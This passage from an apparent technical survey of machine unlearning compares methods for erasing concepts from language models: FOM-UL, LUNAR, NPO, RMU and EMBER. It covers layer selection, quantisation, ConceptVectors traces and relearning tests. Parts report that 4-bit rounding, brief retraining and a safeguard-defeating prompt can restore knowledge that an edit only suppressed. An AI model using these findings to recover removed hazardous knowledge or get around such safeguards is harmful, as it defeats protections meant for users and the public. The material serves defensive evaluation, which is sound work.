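| Entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

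Erasing a random direction with matched energy changed the distance by less than 1%. The erased concept directions therefore carried some information about each concept, and more of it in the upper layers. Erasing entailment at layer 3 would achieve almost nothing, presumably because the model has not yet compared the two sentences. Even in the best case, erasure left about nine-tenths of the distance. The pairs may differ in ways that a single linear direction can't capture.

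The erasures passed 8 of 11 checks of whether each affected only its own concept. One failure was on a task so easy that BERT scored 96.3% before any erasure, which makes it a poor test. Billa presents the experiment only as supporting evidence. It erased each layer separately, so it doesn't measure what scrubbing all 12 together would remove or damage.

### Adding layers until the model forgets

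Ranjan and colleagues' method, FOM-UL, uses the results of an edit to decide how many layers to change. Before training, it scores each layer once by dividing the size of the layer's forget gradient by the size of its retain gradient. A high score means that changing the layer affects the material to be forgotten more than the material to be retained.

1. Select the layers whose score is above a threshold, up to a maximum number.
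2. Train parts of those layers to do worse on the forget set, to move away from the original model's predictions on it, and to do well on the retain set.
3. Measure how much of the forgotten text the model still reproduces. If it is too much, add the highest-scoring layer not yet selected and train again.

In principle, adding a layer to the set can't worsen the best possible result, since training could leave that layer unchanged, but in practice it may do harm. The scores also stay fixed, so the method can't detect a layer that becomes more important through self-repair after the first edits.

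Llama-3.2-1B's answers to TOFU questions originally scored 58.0 out of 100 for overlap with the material to be forgotten and 29.0 for overlap with the retained answers. FOM-UL lowered the first score to 12.4 and left the second at 29.0. LUNAR, which redirects activations, lowered them to 12.8 and 20.6. Ranjan and colleagues give an overlap of 5 as an example of when to stop, well below FOM-UL's 12.4. FOM-UL may have stopped because the score had levelled off or training had reached its time limit.

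Choosing layers accounts for only part of FOM-UL's gain. With the standard loss NPO, training only FOM-UL's layers instead of every layer improved removal, lowering the score on forgotten material from 20.6 to 15.8, but the score on retained material barely changed (23.6 to 23.4). The full method raised the retained score to 29.0, and that rise must come from its other parts.

### Why rounding can undo an edit

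Developers often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. This rounds the weight to one of at most 256 values with 8 bits or 16 with 4 bits, so over the same range, the gaps between 4-bit values are about 17 times as wide as those between 8-bit values. The rounding can erase an edit that is small compared with these gaps.

Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1 and an edit adds 0.01 to every weight. A weight of 0.32 becomes 0.33, and both round to 0.3. A weight of 0.345, which rounds to 0.3, becomes 0.355, which rounds to 0.4. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounded values, about one in ten crosses a rounding boundary and moves by 0.1, ten times as far as intended. The other nine round to the same value as they would have without the edit. An edit that makes larger changes to fewer weights loses less to rounding.

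Ranjan and colleagues tested this by rounding the edited Llama-3.2-1B models. The table shows overlap with the forgotten material, so lower is better. The SURE method updates a sparse selection of the model's modules.

| Method | Before rounding | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, every layer | 20.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| LUNAR | 12.8 | 31.4 | 38.8 |
| SURE with NPO | 16.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| FOM-UL | 12.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 |

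At 4 bits, FOM-UL is level with SURE, and its score has almost doubled. But it kept more of the retained material than SURE, scoring 20.4 compared with 18.0.

The paper also estimates that 0.9% of edited weights moved by at least half the gap between 4-bit values with NPO on every layer, compared with 5.6% for FOM-UL. Half a gap is only a rough threshold, because whether a weight crosses a boundary also depends on where it starts. The paper also reports that FOM-UL's median change was 1.18 times that threshold, which would put more than half of the weights above it, so the median and the 5.6% can't both describe the same weights.

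Choosing layers carefully does not guarantee that an edit will survive rounding. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the edits made by TULIP, which chooses a loss layer for each token, held up less well than LUNAR's when the model was rounded to 4 bits. Anyone editing a model should therefore test it in the format that people will use.

### What the chosen layers can miss

A model can stop giving an answer while the weights behind it stay almost the same. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such weights in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They searched the second matrix of each MLP, where every neuron has a vector that it writes into the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it promotes. One vector promoted "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and other pieces of words from the Harry Potter books.

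Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, has 285 concepts with such a vector, 105 in Llama-2-7B-chat and 180 in OLMo-7B. The team checked that adding noise to each vector changed answers about its concept much more than answers about other concepts. They then applied several unlearning methods and compared the 200 tokens each vector promoted most strongly before and after unlearning. In the table, which covers Llama-2, a token similarity of 1 means the list did not change. The other columns measure how closely answers match the original model's, also from 0 to 1.

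| Method | Token similarity | Answers about the concept | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU, enhanced version | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| MEMIT, trained to give uncertain answers | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damaging the concept's vector only | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient ascent and NPO changed the answers a lot but barely changed the vectors. This was not just because training had changed the attention weights instead, since a version of NPO that trained only the MLPs, with an added penalty to protect other text, still left the token similarity at 0.983. MEMIT edited four layers and changed the vectors more. It also caused the largest loss of answers about the concept while harming unrelated answers less than the other unlearning methods did.

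The last row shows the limit of a very small edit. Damaging one vector left unrelated answers almost intact, but answers about the concept still matched the original ones fairly closely, so other weights must hold some of the information about the concept.

An unchanged vector matters most if an attacker can reactivate it. Across ten concepts in Llama-2, the concept's neuron had an average activation of 2.50 on relevant questions in the original model and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO, a preference-training method. A prompt optimised to defeat the model's safeguards raised it to 2.92. Hong and colleagues conclude that common methods mostly suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. This evidence covers only concepts with a clear vector in the middle or upper layers, and an edit could have removed other traces that the benchmark doesn't track.

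Knowledge can also be outside the layers altogether, in the token embeddings. The embedding of "Hogwarts", for example, may already link it to "wand". Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, developed EMBER to remove such links. It describes the embeddings as sums of shared directions, each of which only 1% of the tokens may use. It keeps the directions that are much stronger in tokens from texts about the concept than in tokens from neutral texts, and asks a language model to confirm that they fit the concept. For each affected token $t$, it then changes the embedding $e_t$ to

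$$e_t - \delta\sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

where $F$ is the set of directions linked to the concept, $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of direction $z_i$ the token contains, and $\delta$ sets the strength. The edit changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept.

The team combined EMBER with each of four methods that edit MLPs and tested 18 concepts. The table shows three of the methods. CRISP and SNMF find a concept's features in MLP activations and suppress them. The figures show Gemma-2-2B's accuracy as a percentage, and random guessing would score 25% on multiple-choice questions.

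| Method | Concept, multiple choice | Concept, open questions | Similar subjects, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER alone | 49.4 | 25.3 | 86.4 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 7.3 | 72.4 |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9 | 12.0 | 80.8 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 2.1 | 70.9 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 10.1 | 82.0 |
| SNMF | 43.7 | 12.9 | 69.9 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 37.7 | 9.7 | 77.8 |

Adding EMBER improved removal and reduced damage on multiple-choice questions for all three methods in the table. But on open questions, adding it to RMU or CRISP led the edited models to answer more questions about the concept correctly. Suslik and colleagues had chosen the settings for multiple-choice questions, and the combined edits may have been gentler in other ways. Adding random noise to the same embeddings left multiple-choice accuracy at 62.2%, compared with 49.4% for EMBER alone, so the direction of the edit matters as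 well as the choice of tokens.

### Relearning tests

A relearning test checks whether an edit removed knowledge or only hid it. The tester briefly fine-tunes the edited model on some material related to the concept, then measures how much of the knowledge returns. If the model recovers much more than the training material covered, the rest was probably still in the weights.

The questions must therefore cover facts that are not in the new training text, because otherwise the model may just be learning them again. It also helps to give the same training to a reference model that never had the knowledge, since any model might infer some answers from related text. The amount of training matters too, because any model will learn the subject with enough training.

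*Where Identity Lives* tested whether retraining an edited Qwen2.5-VL on some of the people it had been made to forget would restore its knowledge of the others. The people were invented, so facts about one gave little help in guessing facts about another. Before retraining, the model answered 36% of questions about forgotten people correctly after the localised edit and 40% after gradient ascent on every layer. Retraining on 10%, 20% or 30% of those people raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.3 and 19.7 percentage points respectively. Gradient ascent had also damaged the model's general ability to answer, so part of the 19.7-point rise may have come from repairing that damage rather than recovering forgotten facts.

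Suslik and colleagues retrained their edited models on a few paragraphs about each concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, retraining brought accuracy back to 70–76% after earlier methods, but only to 35% after SNMF and EMBER together. Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP lowered the accuracy after retraining by 31–33% in Llama and by 16–24% in Gemma. Some of the paragraphs may have contained answers to the test questions, but the researchers tested every method the same way. The large difference suggests that the embeddings help a model recover what an edit to its layers has suppressed.

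### Comparing sets of layers on removal and damage

Someone choosing among several sets of layers can plot each set as a point, with removal on one axis and damage on the other. They can discard any set if another removes the concept better and does less damage. The remaining sets form the removal–damage frontier, along which better removal always means more damage.

Ranjan and colleagues report figures for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. They kept the unlearning loss the same and varied only which layers they edited. They give two scores from 0 to 100: one for material the model should forget, where lower is better, and one for material it should retain, where higher is better.

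| Layers edited | Forgotten material | Retained material | Beaten on both by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 23.5 | 28.5 | Best 2, best 4, best 8 |
| Best 2 | 19.0 | 28.9 | Best 4, best 8 |
| Best 4 | 14.2 | 29.1 | – |
| Best 8 | 13.0 | 29.0 | – |
| 12, from all depths | 12.8 | 28.0 | – |
| Layers 1–4 | 48.0 | 20.5 | All the others |

Layers 1–4 are a poor choice by both measures. The best set of the same size is mostly in the upper half of the network. Editing only one or two layers removes too little of the concept and doesn't preserve more than editing a larger set, so the remaining options are sets of 4, 8 and 12 layers.

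Both scores typically varied by about 0.3 points across repeated runs of the full FOM-UL method, so smaller differences could be chance. Going from 4 layers to 8 improves removal by 1.2 points and loses 0.1 points on retained material. Going from 8 to 12 improves removal by only 0.2 points and loses 1.0 point on retained material, so 12 is hard to justify. Eight layers is therefore the best choice here, unless the editor has a separate reason to change as little as possible. FOM-UL's stopping rule did slightly better than eight layers, with scores of 12.4 and 29.0.

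Which sets of layers lie on the frontier depends on how removal and retention are measured. The retained scores here come from questions about the retain set, which the training was designed to protect, so a model could score well on them and still get worse at arithmetic or become less fluent. An editor who expects attackers should use accuracy after relearning as the removal score, and should measure it in the rounded model if people will use that version. As in a layer sweep, the final score should come from questions that were not used to choose the layers.
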